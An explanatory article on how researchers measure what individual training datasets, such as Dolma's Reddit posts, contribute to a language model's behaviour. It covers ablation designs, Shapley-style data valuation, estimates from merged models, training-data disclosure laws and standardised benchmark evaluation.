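# Measuring how individual training datasets change a model's behaviour

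## What it means for a dataset to change a model

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns almost everything it can do from text that its developers collect. To find out what one dataset in that collection contributes, researchers run a dataset ablation. They train models with and without the dataset, or with a changed version of it, and compare how the models behave. For example, they could test whether leaving out posts from the discussion site Reddit would make a model less biased.

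*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open training collection in which Reddit supplies 89 billion of about 3.06 trillion tokens (words or word pieces), a little under 3%. Anyone can count the insults and stereotypes in those posts, but to know how the posts change a model, we have to compare it with one trained on only the other 97%. That model may learn the same stereotypes from news pages or novels. It will also be trained without whatever Reddit users write against them.

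Guessing a dataset's effect from its text can go badly wrong. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed sources one at a time from the Pile, another open collection. Wikipedia was among its cleanest parts, with half the average profanity. Yet the model trained without Wikipedia, on about 2% less text, scored 4.2% higher on toxic generation, a measure of how readily a model produces insulting or obscene text. Removing books, the most profane source, lowered the score by 6.2%, as expected. Each figure comes from one training run, so the Wikipedia result could be partly due to chance.

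Counting has some use. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to favour a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its key words occur together more often in the training text. But that pattern holds between sentences within one body of text, and doesn't show the effect of removing a source. The paper also compared models trained with and without Reddit. Without it, gender scores moved closer to neutral, while race scores moved in opposite directions on two tests.

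### How training turns text into a model

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random parameters and repeats one small correction many times. The training program takes a batch of passages, checks how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and shifts the parameters in the direction that would have raised it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, give a formula for this step, which in simpler notation is

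$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g(\theta_{\text{old}}, B)$$

$\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the parameters before and after the step, and $B$ is the batch. The loss is a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the real next tokens. Its gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the correction.

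The correction depends on the text only through $B$, but it also depends on $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which every earlier batch has shaped. The same Reddit post therefore changes the parameters differently depending on what came before it, so a dataset has no fixed effect across training runs.

Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text. Midtraining is a shorter late stage on selected text, and post-training turns the result into an assistant. Post-training for OLMo 2, an open family of models, uses example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers can change the data at any stage, so they have to name the stage when they make a claim about a dataset's effect. Timing matters even within pretraining. Lesci and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of open models,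 best retained text from the last part of its first pass through the data.

Researchers use a handful of terms for what they vary and what they hold fixed:

- The corpus is the collection of training text. A data recipe specifies it in full: the sources, their proportions, and the filtering and deduplication (removal of repeated text) that the developers apply.
- The token budget is the total number of tokens a model trains on. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 passages, with 2,048 tokens to predict in each passage, which comes to about 300 billion tokens.
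- A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training.
- The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. The bias benchmarks in the Reddit comparison consist of paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. A score of 50% means that the model favours the stereotype no more often than its opposite.

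### The effect as a difference between averages

With these terms, the effect of a dataset has an exact definition:

$$\Delta_m(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[m(A(D,\xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[m(A(D\setminus S,\xi))\big]$$

$D$ is the whole corpus, $S$ is the dataset being studied, and $D\setminus S$ is the corpus without it. $A$ is the training procedure, meaning everything the experimenter holds fixed (the model's design, the token budget, the learning rate). $\xi$ stands for the random choices in a run, and $A(D,\xi)$ is the resulting model. The function $m$ turns that model into a number, such as its score on a bias benchmark, and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average over the random choices. If models trained with Reddit averaged 62% on the benchmark and models trained without it averaged 60%, Reddit's effect would be two percentage points. Removal is the simplest case, but the same subtraction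 works when experimenters add, replace or reweight data.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies this with-minus-without difference to single documents. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls the same difference of expectations "mean influence". *Rewriting History* (2025) takes the underlying idea from causality theory, where a causal effect is a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data.

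Nobody can compute the expectations exactly, so researchers estimate them by training several models and averaging. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, of about 112 million parameters, for each of three corpora. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. They compared how accurately the two groups predicted the document's tokens. The models that had trained on a report printed in capital letters were 65 percentage points more accurate on it than those that had not. For a notice about stock options, the gap was under 4 points, because the corpus held near-copies of the same notice. So $\Delta_m(S)$ depends on the rest of $D$ as well as on $S$. If other sources in $D$ supply the same material, removing $S$ changes little, however much the models learned from it.

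An average over training runs can also miss part of a dataset's effect. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A dataset could similarly leave the expected bias unchanged while making any one model's bias harder to predict.

### Why the two models are never the same run

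The cleanest comparison would be between the outcomes of the same training run with and without the Reddit posts. This is impossible because a run either includes the posts or leaves them out. In any single case, only one of the two outcomes can be observed, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Reusing the seed doesn't isolate the effect of removing a dataset. A seed determines how the program shuffles a particular list of documents, so a shorter list gives different batches. An experimenter can keep the remaining documents in their old order, but after the first altered batch the program computes every update from different parameters. The two runs then diverge, and some of the gap between their final scores may be due to chance. Averaging over seeds reduces this chance variation, which is why the formula includes an expectation.

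Lesci and colleagues point out that an average over many training runs describes an architecture (a type of model and the way it is trained), whereas people often want to know about one specific model. Researchers can estimate whether Reddit text tends to make models of a given kind more biased by training such models repeatedly, but it is harder to tell whether Reddit text made a particular company's released model biased.

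Lesci and colleagues found a way to study the narrower question of memorisation within a single training run. They measured how much better a model became at predicting a batch after training on it, then subtracted the improvement over the same steps on text the model never trained on. The untrained text provides a comparison within the run, assuming that both sets of text would otherwise have improved in parallel. A bias score, however, describes the whole model, and a single run doesn't include a second model trained without Reddit data for comparison.

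### From the Pretrainer's Guide to open corpora

In 2023 developers chose pretraining data largely by intuition and precedent, and they rarely published the effects of their choices. The *Pretrainer's Guide* tried to replace some of that guesswork with measurement. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, varying the age of the text, the filters for quality and toxicity, and the mix of sources (which they call domains).

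One study tested the effect of data age by building versions of the same web corpus with cut-offs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each year between the pretraining text and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, and later training on data from the same period as the test did not remove the loss. The study also tested the effect of quality, using an automatic classifier that favours text resembling well-edited sources. Dropping the worst-scoring 9% of documents raised question-answering results by 2.5% on average. Results improved most on biomedical and academic questions, although the classifier rated text from those fields among the lowest, and they got worse on questions about books.

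The toxicity filter shows how hard such results are to interpret. At its strictest setting it removed 39% of the documents, and the models produced less toxic text but became worse at recognising it. Question-answering performance fell by 2.7%, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledged might be due to the smaller quantity of text. They could also afford to run each experiment only once, so they could not average over random seeds. The study established the importance of data choices more firmly than the size of any single effect.

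Repeating such work outside a large company required a corpus that was large, varied and public. The older open corpora were small by 2024 standards. Soldaini and colleagues put the web corpus C4 at 175 billion tokens and the Pile at 387 billion. Some bigger collections contained only web pages. Dolma combined web pages, code, scientific papers, books, Reddit posts and encyclopedias, and its makers released both the text and the software used to prepare it. FineWeb, Zyda and the corpora behind the LLM360 and MAP-Neo models appeared at around the same time.

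Soldaini and colleagues also used ablations to build Dolma. To test each major decision about the data, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on data with that decision applied and compared it with a baseline model that had the same design and training method. They stopped each run at 150 billion tokens because training every model to completion would have cost too much.

### Who can run the experiment now

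A company with its own corpus and computing cluster can test any dataset its budget allows. Even for such a company, full retraining for every candidate mixture is often infeasible, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes, so developers use rules of thumb and small trials instead.

University researchers can use models that others have already trained. Yahia and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, evaluated more than 780 released checkpoints. Their Reddit comparison came from DataDecide, a set of open models whose makers varied the data recipe and kept the rest of training fixed. Using existing models saves nearly all the cost, but researchers can study only the datasets that somebody else chose to remove.

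Researchers who want to choose the pretraining data themselves can work at a very small scale. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports pretraining experiments on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced measured bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias to the same degree. This comparison controls for the amount of data removed, which the 2023 toxicity experiments did not do, and it is practical because the model is so small. The result may not hold for a large model.

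### What disclosure laws leave out

None of these groups can repeat the experiment on a leading commercial model, because they don't have its data recipe. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish only a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, providers that don't comply have risked a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

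The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains that make up the top 10% by volume of scraped content. Reddit's address could well appear on such a list. But providers need not give the exact mix of sources. For each type of content, such as text or images, they report only which of three broad ranges the total size across all sources falls into. They also need not identify individual works. The Commission deliberately let them keep exactly how they curated the data confidential, and they disclose even less about licensed data.

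An outsider could therefore learn that a company scraped Reddit, but not how many posts remained after filtering or what share of the training tokens they made up. Without those figures, nobody can rebuild the company's model or build a matching one that leaves Reddit out. The Commission mentioned researchers among those who should benefit from the summary, but designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a list of sources may be enough for that.

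Compliance has also been slow. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

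California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

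Even with a complete recipe, an outsider would still need the text itself, some of it under licence, and enough computing power to train on it more than once. Soldaini and colleagues instead built the Dolma corpus by following the known practices of commercial developers as closely as they could. Researchers can test the effect of removing Reddit from such a corpus and argue that a commercial model built from similar sources would change in the same way, but only the company can check this on its own model.

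## Designing the comparison: removing, adding, replacing and reweighting data

Anyone with an open corpus such as Dolma can change the data in four ways. Removing Dolma's Reddit data shows what a model loses without it when all the other sources remain. Adding Reddit to a mixture that lacked it shows what a developer would gain by collecting it. Replacing Reddit with another source compares two sets of text that could fill the same place in the mixture. Reweighting keeps every source but changes how often the training program draws on each one, which helps a developer decide how much Reddit to use.

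Soldaini and colleagues used replacement to decide how to format Reddit threads for Dolma. One version treated every post and comment as a separate document, a second joined the comments in a thread into a dialogue, and a third put a post and all its comments into one document. Models trained on separate documents scored best, perhaps because the formatting that joined the pieces was artificial. All three versions contained Reddit, so the experiment couldn't show whether to include Reddit at all.

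Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of reweighting. To train Beam, an open-weight model, the company sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers, kept the top nine, and tested several schedules for repeating the better tiers more often. The best schedule used each text about 1.5 times on average and at most about twice. A model that drew evenly on the nine tiers would have needed roughly 10% more computation to predict text as well as one trained on the best schedule.

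### What takes the place of the removed text

An experimenter who removes a dataset has to decide what to do with the training time it would have filled. For example, a single pass through Dolma covers 3.06 trillion tokens, or about 2.97 trillion without Reddit.

If the experimenter removes Reddit and adds nothing in its place, the model also gets 3% less training, and a lower score could come from either difference. The experimenter could instead keep the token budget the same by repeating 89 billion of the remaining tokens, which compares Reddit posts with a second pass over other text. New text, such as news articles, could also fill the gap, but the result would then depend on the news as much as on Reddit. If measured bias fell, Reddit might have been raising it, or the extra news might have lowered it.

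The *Pretrainer's Guide* removed domains of different sizes, so its results mix the effect of having less text with the effect of losing particular content. Longpre and colleagues grouped the Pile's 22 sources into nine domains and removed one at a time, deliberately leaving the domains at their natural sizes. Removing Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web, took away 27% of the text and lowered average question-answering performance by 4.8%, the largest drop of the nine. Some of that drop may be due to having less text, but quantity can't explain the whole pattern. Removing books (7% of the text) lowered performance by 2.7%, while removing code and mathematics (19%) lowered it by only 0.1%, although each figure comes from one run. A better way to separate the two effects is to train another model with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed, as in the BabyLM experiment on toxic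 sentences.

Most ablations train on far less text than the corpus contains, so other data replaces whatever is removed. A sample of 150 billion tokens from Dolma contains about 4.4 billion tokens of Reddit. If the experimenter samples from Dolma without Reddit, another 4.4 billion tokens of web pages, code and papers take their place. This keeps the budget equal without repeating text, but it hides the effect of having a smaller corpus. For example, Soldaini and colleagues tested a strict filter for toxic and sexual content that removed roughly 30% of the web text, and a permissive one that removed about 6%. Models generally scored higher with the strict filter, but both filters left more than enough text for a 150-billion-token sample, so the test didn't penalise the strict one for removing more. The team chose the permissive filter for the real corpus because they needed the tokens.

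Short trials can also overstate the value of a scarce source. Beam's pretraining went over its text 1.73 times on average, and over its code 2.32 times. A small model with a short token budget doesn't need to repeat any data, so it would train on fresh text where the final model would train on repeats. Reflection AI therefore shrinks each source in proportion to the token budget, so that the small models repeat each source about as often as the final model will.

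### Two datasets that overlap

Suppose a model scores 40 on a benchmark when its corpus contains neither dataset A nor dataset B, 50 when it contains only one of them, and 52 when it contains both. The two datasets together add 12 points, but three reasonable calculations give different values for each dataset's contribution.

| Method | Calculation | Credit to each dataset | Sum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
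| Leave one out of the full corpus | 52 − 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Add one alone | 50 − 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley average | (10 + 2) / 2 | 6 | 12 |

Leaving out one dataset at a time credits each with only 2 points, because the other still supplies the material they share. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the corpus contains the same item twice, so leaving out either copy changes nothing and both get zero credit. Adding each dataset alone instead counts the shared material twice.

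The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. *Data Shapley* (2019) applies it to training data, with either single examples or whole sources as the players. One imagines the datasets joining the corpus in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when a given dataset joins. A joins first in half of the orders, for a gain of 10, and second in the other half, for a gain of 2. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ datasets,

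$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score of a model trained with the datasets in $S$, and the fraction is the share of dataset orderings in which exactly those datasets come before dataset $i$. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that only this rule satisfies four conditions: a dataset that never changes the score gets no credit, interchangeable datasets get equal credit, a dataset's credit for the sum of two benchmark scores is the sum of its credits for each, and all the credits add up to the total gain.

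These are sensible conditions for paying data suppliers, but they don't make 6 points the true contribution of A. Adding or removing datasets in this example never changes the score by 6. The correct figure depends on the developer's decision. A developer who has both datasets and deletes A loses 2 points, one who has neither and acquires A gains 10, and one who has to delete both loses 12.

A dataset's Shapley value also depends on which other datasets are being valued. Suppose somebody adds a copy of A that teaches the model nothing new. A's credit falls from 6 to about 3.7, though neither A nor its effect on any model has changed. The copy also gets about 3.7, so the two together get about 7.3, and B's credit drops from 6 to about 4.7. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to this result because a reseller could profit by repackaging other people's work. The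 Banzhaf value is a different average that gives every combination of the other datasets the same weight, and it would credit B with 4 points here. *Data Banzhaf* argues for it because random noise in the models' scores is least likely to change its ranking of the data.

The effect of one dataset can also depend on another. If a model scored 40 with neither dataset or only one of them, and 52 with both, the estimated effect of each would be 12 points when measured by removing it from the pair, but zero when measured by adding it alone.

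In the *Pretrainer's Guide*, Longpre and colleagues found that removing the Pile's academic papers raised performance on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. Overlap is a likely explanation for this strange result. They suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that much of the academic material was still in the corpus after the papers were removed. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that a model learns nothing from academic papers. Biomedical papers seem to have been harder to replace, since removing them lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

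Researchers rarely compute Shapley values for pretraining data exactly, because they would need to train a model on every combination of datasets. For a mixture of $K$ languages, that means $2^K - 1$ models, according to *ShapleyLaw* (2026). The nine domains of the Pile would take 511 models, whereas removing each domain once takes nine models and a baseline. To avoid training a model for every combination, *ShapleyLaw* estimates how much each language lowers the loss at each step of one training run and sums these estimates.

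Leaving one dataset out takes less compute, but the effects can be hard to see. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing whole datasets, notes that a single dataset tends to add little to a large collection. For its leave-one-out scores, it measured what the dataset added to a smaller, randomly drawn collection.

### At which stage to change the data

Only training from scratch can produce a model that has never seen the dataset at all. It is also the most expensive design. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a public testbed in which participants choose the data and the training procedure is fixed. They give the cost of one run at each of five scales, in hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training:

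| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 |
| 1.4 billion | 144 billion | 1,200 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 |

At the second scale, removing nine domains one at a time would take ten runs and 2,400 hours, and computing exact Shapley values would take more than 120,000 hours. At the largest scale, the same ten runs would take 73,000 hours. Researchers therefore train small models, which may lack the ability that the data is supposed to improve. Soldaini and colleagues give code as an example. Researchers can't fully measure what code contributes until a model can write working programs, which models can typically do only after further training on instructions.

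Changing only the later training data of a partly trained model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Beam's midtraining used 950 billion tokens, about 4% as many as its pretraining. All the models in such an experiment can also start from the same checkpoint, so their initial parameters don't differ. But if pretraining included Reddit, leaving Reddit out of midtraining shows only the effect of additional Reddit data. The timing could also inflate the effect, since the Pythia models best retained data from late in their first pass through the training set.

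Post-training datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, so experimenters can vary them more freely. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) treats whole collections of human preferences as the players in the Shapley calculation and values each by the behaviour of the resulting assistant. Post-training can still take a lot of compute. Reflection AI pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then spent four weeks on 10,500 chips of the same type on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. An experimenter who changes only post-training data also can't tell how much of a behaviour came from pretraining.

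Researchers can change the data at one stage of training and measure the effect after a later one. Longpre and colleagues changed the pretraining data, then trained every model on the same question-answering examples before testing it. Their scores measure the differences that remained after this shared training, which may be closer to what users of a finished assistant would notice.

### How Dolma, FineWeb and Beam ran their tests

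In the Dolma ablations, Soldaini and colleagues tracked each 1.2-billion-parameter model and its baseline on eight benchmarks throughout training. They chose benchmarks that other researchers already used, that covered varied abilities, and that they could keep out of the training data. For web text, they started from an unfiltered baseline and tested quality filters, then content filters, then the whole sequence including paragraph deduplication, and found that the gains accumulated. Neither deleting nor masking personal details had an effect, as they expected, since this changed only about 0.02% of documents. They acknowledged that decisions based on one small model design might not suit larger models.

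*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method with a second run added. FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token corpus that the company Hugging Face built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. For every version of the dataset, the researchers trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of equal size and with a different seed. They then compared the versions' average scores. Averaging reduces the effect of an unlucky sample or seed, though an average of two runs can still have a sizeable error.

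Penedo and colleagues tested most filters by training models on about 28 billion tokens each. They used 350 billion tokens per model for some deduplication tests and for runs that checked the combined effect of several steps. In total, they trained more than 70 models, using an estimated 80,000 H100 hours. The baseline for each test already included the steps they had accepted before, so each result measures only what a filter adds to those steps. Filters that overlap might have shown different effects if tested in another order.

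Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots would help, but the resulting models barely improved. In one test, they took an old snapshot from which this process had deleted about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the roughly 31 billion tokens that remained, and another on 171 billion tokens from the deleted part, after removing the duplicates within it. The second model did better. The text that remained contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the deleted text. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

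Reflection AI had many small, specialised datasets to choose from for midtraining, and it tested each one with smaller models and shorter runs. In each test, half of the training data came from the mixture used in the company's previous large run, and the other half came from the new dataset. The first half stayed the same across tests, so the company could compare the new datasets with each other. It could also see early whether a dataset harmed abilities that the model already had.

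Giving a small dataset half of the training mixture makes its effect easier to detect, but most sources will have a far smaller share of the final mixture, and many effects won't shrink in proportion. A source that is useful at 2% might be harmful at 50%, where the model trains on the same examples repeatedly or gets too little other data. If the control model trains entirely on the established mixture, the experiment also becomes a replacement test, in which the new source has to be better than the data it displaces rather than just useful.

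### What has to stay the same

In all of these designs, the two models should differ only in their data. They must have the same architecture, number of parameters, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and token budget. They must also have the same optimiser (the algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters), optimiser settings and any later training.

Li, Fang and colleagues built DataComp-LM because researchers had often tested ways to improve training data on the same benchmarks but with different architectures, learning rates or amounts of computation. If a model trained on dataset A then beats one trained on dataset B, A might be the better dataset, or the difference might come from how the models were trained. In DataComp-LM, participants either filter a common pool of web text or combine sources of their own. The organisers supply the training code and settings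 for each scale, and score every model on 53 tasks. In their own experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, changing only the details of the filter moved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 35% to 44%. The DataDecide models also vary the data while keeping the training settings fixed at each scale.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, report both a controlled comparison and an uncontrolled one. They collected text that is openly licensed or out of copyright to find out whether a good language model could be trained on it. To set the proportions, they trained a separate model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. This is the "add one alone" measure, which doesn't account for overlap between sources.

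In the controlled comparison, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, with the same tokenizer and settings. The model trained on their corpus scored higher on every benchmark than those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections. It also beat the FineWeb model on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, but did clearly worse on three tests of common sense. They also retrained their model without one source, a set of task-like examples that might have given it an unfair advantage, and found little change except on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

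Kandpal and colleagues then trained a larger model, Comma, and compared it with Meta's first Llama model and several others. Comma and Llama both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, and Comma's architecture closely follows Llama's. Comma did better than all of the models with the same budget on more than half of the benchmarks. This may not be due to the data, because any of several other differences could have raised the scores. Kandpal and colleagues built their own tokenizer, so a trillion tokens may not be the same amount of text for each model. They also chose their own learning-rate schedule and finished with a phase on selected high-quality sources. The final model is an average of ten checkpoints from that phase, a technique they took from the developers of a later Llama generation.

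The comparison with Llama shows that someone can build a competitive model from openly licensed text, which was the original question. It can't show how Llama would have scored if Meta had trained it on that text. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the data, and it helps to interpret the larger comparison. Comma did poorly on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The small model had the same weaknesses in the controlled experiment, where only the data varied, so the data is probably responsible.

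Using the same training settings for every dataset can still favour one of them. In the controlled comparison, Kandpal and colleagues doubled weight decay, which keeps parameters small, because this slightly improved performance. They thought the improvement might be due to the amount of repetition in their own corpus. Researchers also disagree about whether one learning rate is fair to every dataset.

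### Estimating ablations by merging models

Training a new model for every mixture is wasteful when the mixtures share most of their text. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, propose training one model on each part of the corpus and combining the models afterwards. All the models start from the same checkpoint. To estimate the result of training on $k$ parts together, the method averages the parameters of the $k$ separate models:

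$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

The researcher then tests the merged model in place of one trained on all $k$ parts. A corpus with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible combinations, but this method needs only $n$ training runs.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained models may not give the same behaviour as training one model on all the datasets, because each model trains without the others' data. The method relies on each model staying close to the common starting point, so that the changes from different datasets approximately add up.

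Na and colleagues tested this mainly on models of 130 million parameters. They trained a starting model on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then trained copies of it on academic papers grouped by field and year, for a billion tokens each. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For 50 random pairs of groups, they compared merged models with models trained on both groups. On text from outside the training sources, the scores of the merged and jointly trained models had a correlation of 0.96. Averaging the two separate models' scores instead of merging the models gave a correlation of 0.82.

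The correlation remained high for whole academic fields, which vary in size, as long as each field's model was built from equally trained pieces. Merging models that had trained for different lengths of time reduced it from 0.98 to 0.79. Evaluating all 231 pairs of 22 fields took about 640 GPU hours with merging and would have taken 2,688 with ordinary training. Merged small models also predicted which pairs would suit models of 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.93.

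Na and colleagues list several limits. They don't know how much shared training the method needs, or how far the copies can drift before merging fails. They gave the parts roughly equal shares and measured only perplexity, which may not reflect how a model behaves. They also compared only mixtures with the same number of parts, so they tested whether merging can predict the effect of replacing one field with another, but not of removing a field without replacing it. A high correlation shows that the method ranks mixtures well, but not that it predicts the size of the differences between them accurately.

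Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, removed two of these limits by weighting the average to represent unequal shares and by testing general knowledge, code and mathematics. They trained seven component models of 1.7 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, then compared the merged models with 96 models trained directly on different mixtures and found a rank correlation of 0.81. Small trial runs needed more than six times as many training tokens to do as well.

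The merged models were worse at distinguishing among the best mixtures. Among the top quarter, the correlation dropped to 0.59, and on general knowledge it was zero. Direct trial runs had much the same problem, probably because good mixtures differ little. Merged models also reached only 81% of the directly trained models' scores on code and 68% on mathematics. The method worked best when half of each component's data was general text. When only a quarter was, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

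Merging can also produce a better model than joint training. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) trained three models separately on academic, synthetic and web text about the climate, then averaged them. Leaving one model at a time out of the average suggested that academic text was the most useful source. But the average of all three also outperformed a model trained on all the text together. Part of a merged model's score can therefore come from the averaging itself, and leaving a model out changes the averaging as well as the data. None of these studies tested whether merging reproduces a difference in social bias, so a researcher would still have to train the models with and without Reddit to measure its effect on bias.

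## Evaluating every model in the same way

A researcher who has trained one model with Reddit and one without has to test both in the same way. The wording of the prompts and the rules for marking answers affect the scores, so two models that behave alike can score differently if their tests differ. Researchers therefore use an evaluation harness, a program that gives every model the same questions in the same format and scores the answers by the same rule.

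### What a harness does

One widely used program is the lm-evaluation-harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how it works and what its developers learned in three years of running it. Given a school science question about what Earth's core is mostly made of, a harness goes through these steps:

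1. **Load the task.** The harness fetches a fixed set of questions with their options (here basalt, iron, magma and quartz) and the correct answers.
2. **Build the prompt.** A template turns each question into text, for example by putting "Question:" in front of it and "Answer:" after it.
3. **Add worked examples.** Many tests put a few solved questions before the real one to show the model what kind of answer to give. A "five-shot" test has five of them.
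4. **Query the model.** The harness can ask for the probability of a particular answer, measure how well the model predicts a whole text, or let the model write until it reaches a stopping point.
5. **Extract an answer.** If the harness has probabilities, it takes the option with the best score. If it has written text, it has to find the answer in it, usually with a search pattern.
6. **Score the answer.** The harness compares the answer with the correct one or, for a programming task, runs the code the model wrote.
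7. **Aggregate.** It averages the scores over all the questions.

Researchers also disagree about how to average scores. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects of unequal size. Biderman and colleagues argue that every question should count equally, and report that the choice of average changes results by several percentage points. The OLMES standard, described below, gives every subject equal weight, and its developers found that this usually made little difference.

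Mistakes in a harness can be hard to notice. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that their own harness had been cutting off the end of long prompts, where the question was. Correcting this and several other errors changed individual scores by up to 51 points.

### What the common tools fix

In the lm-evaluation-harness, each task has a configuration file with a default prompt and scoring rule. If two teams report the same task, the same software version and no changes to the defaults, they have run the same test. Users choose which benchmarks to run.

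*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a written standard that any evaluation harness can implement. It sets the exact prompts for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, provides five hand-picked worked examples for each, and specifies how to turn probabilities into answers. For most of the large benchmarks, it uses a fixed sample of 1,000 questions, because Gu, Tafjord and colleagues expect variation from prompt formats to outweigh the precision gained from more questions.

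Lighteval is a harness from Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb. Its documentation, *Lighteval*, describes thousands of ready-made tasks, tools for writing new ones, and saved results for every question. Lighteval supplies the task and the metric, but the user chooses among several inference programs, the software that loads a model's parameters and computes its output. That choice can also affect the score.

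Gu and colleagues show why such standards were needed. Published scores for Llama 2 13B on the harder part of the ARC science questions ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. On a public leaderboard, it scored almost the same as the newer Llama 3 8B (59.4% against 60.2%), but in Meta's own figures it was 11 points behind (67.6% against 78.6%). The results differed mainly because the evaluators scored the multiple-choice answers in different ways.

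### Scoring the answer's text or its letter

To score by text, the harness shows the question without its options. It puts each option in turn after "Answer:" and computes the probability the model assigns to that option. To score by letter, it lists the options as A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the four letters.

Text scoring suits models early in training because it only requires them to continue a passage. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and it tends to underrate strong models. For example, Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on the harder ARC questions when it answered by letter, but 69.0% with text scoring.

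Letter scoring requires a model to connect each label with its content, which models learn later in training. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU throughout its training. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, but its text scores showed before then that it had learned something. Many dataset ablations stop well before that point. If their models also haven't learned the letter format, a letter-scored test might not distinguish a good dataset from a poor one. Text scoring is then the better choice, and the probabilities it uses can also be early indicators of later ability.

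OLMES scores each model by answer letter and by answer text, and keeps the higher score. This is reasonable for comparing finished models of very different strength, but it can mislead in an ablation. If adding a dataset teaches one model the letter format, OLMES may compare that model's letter score with the other model's text score. Reporting both scores for both models avoids this.

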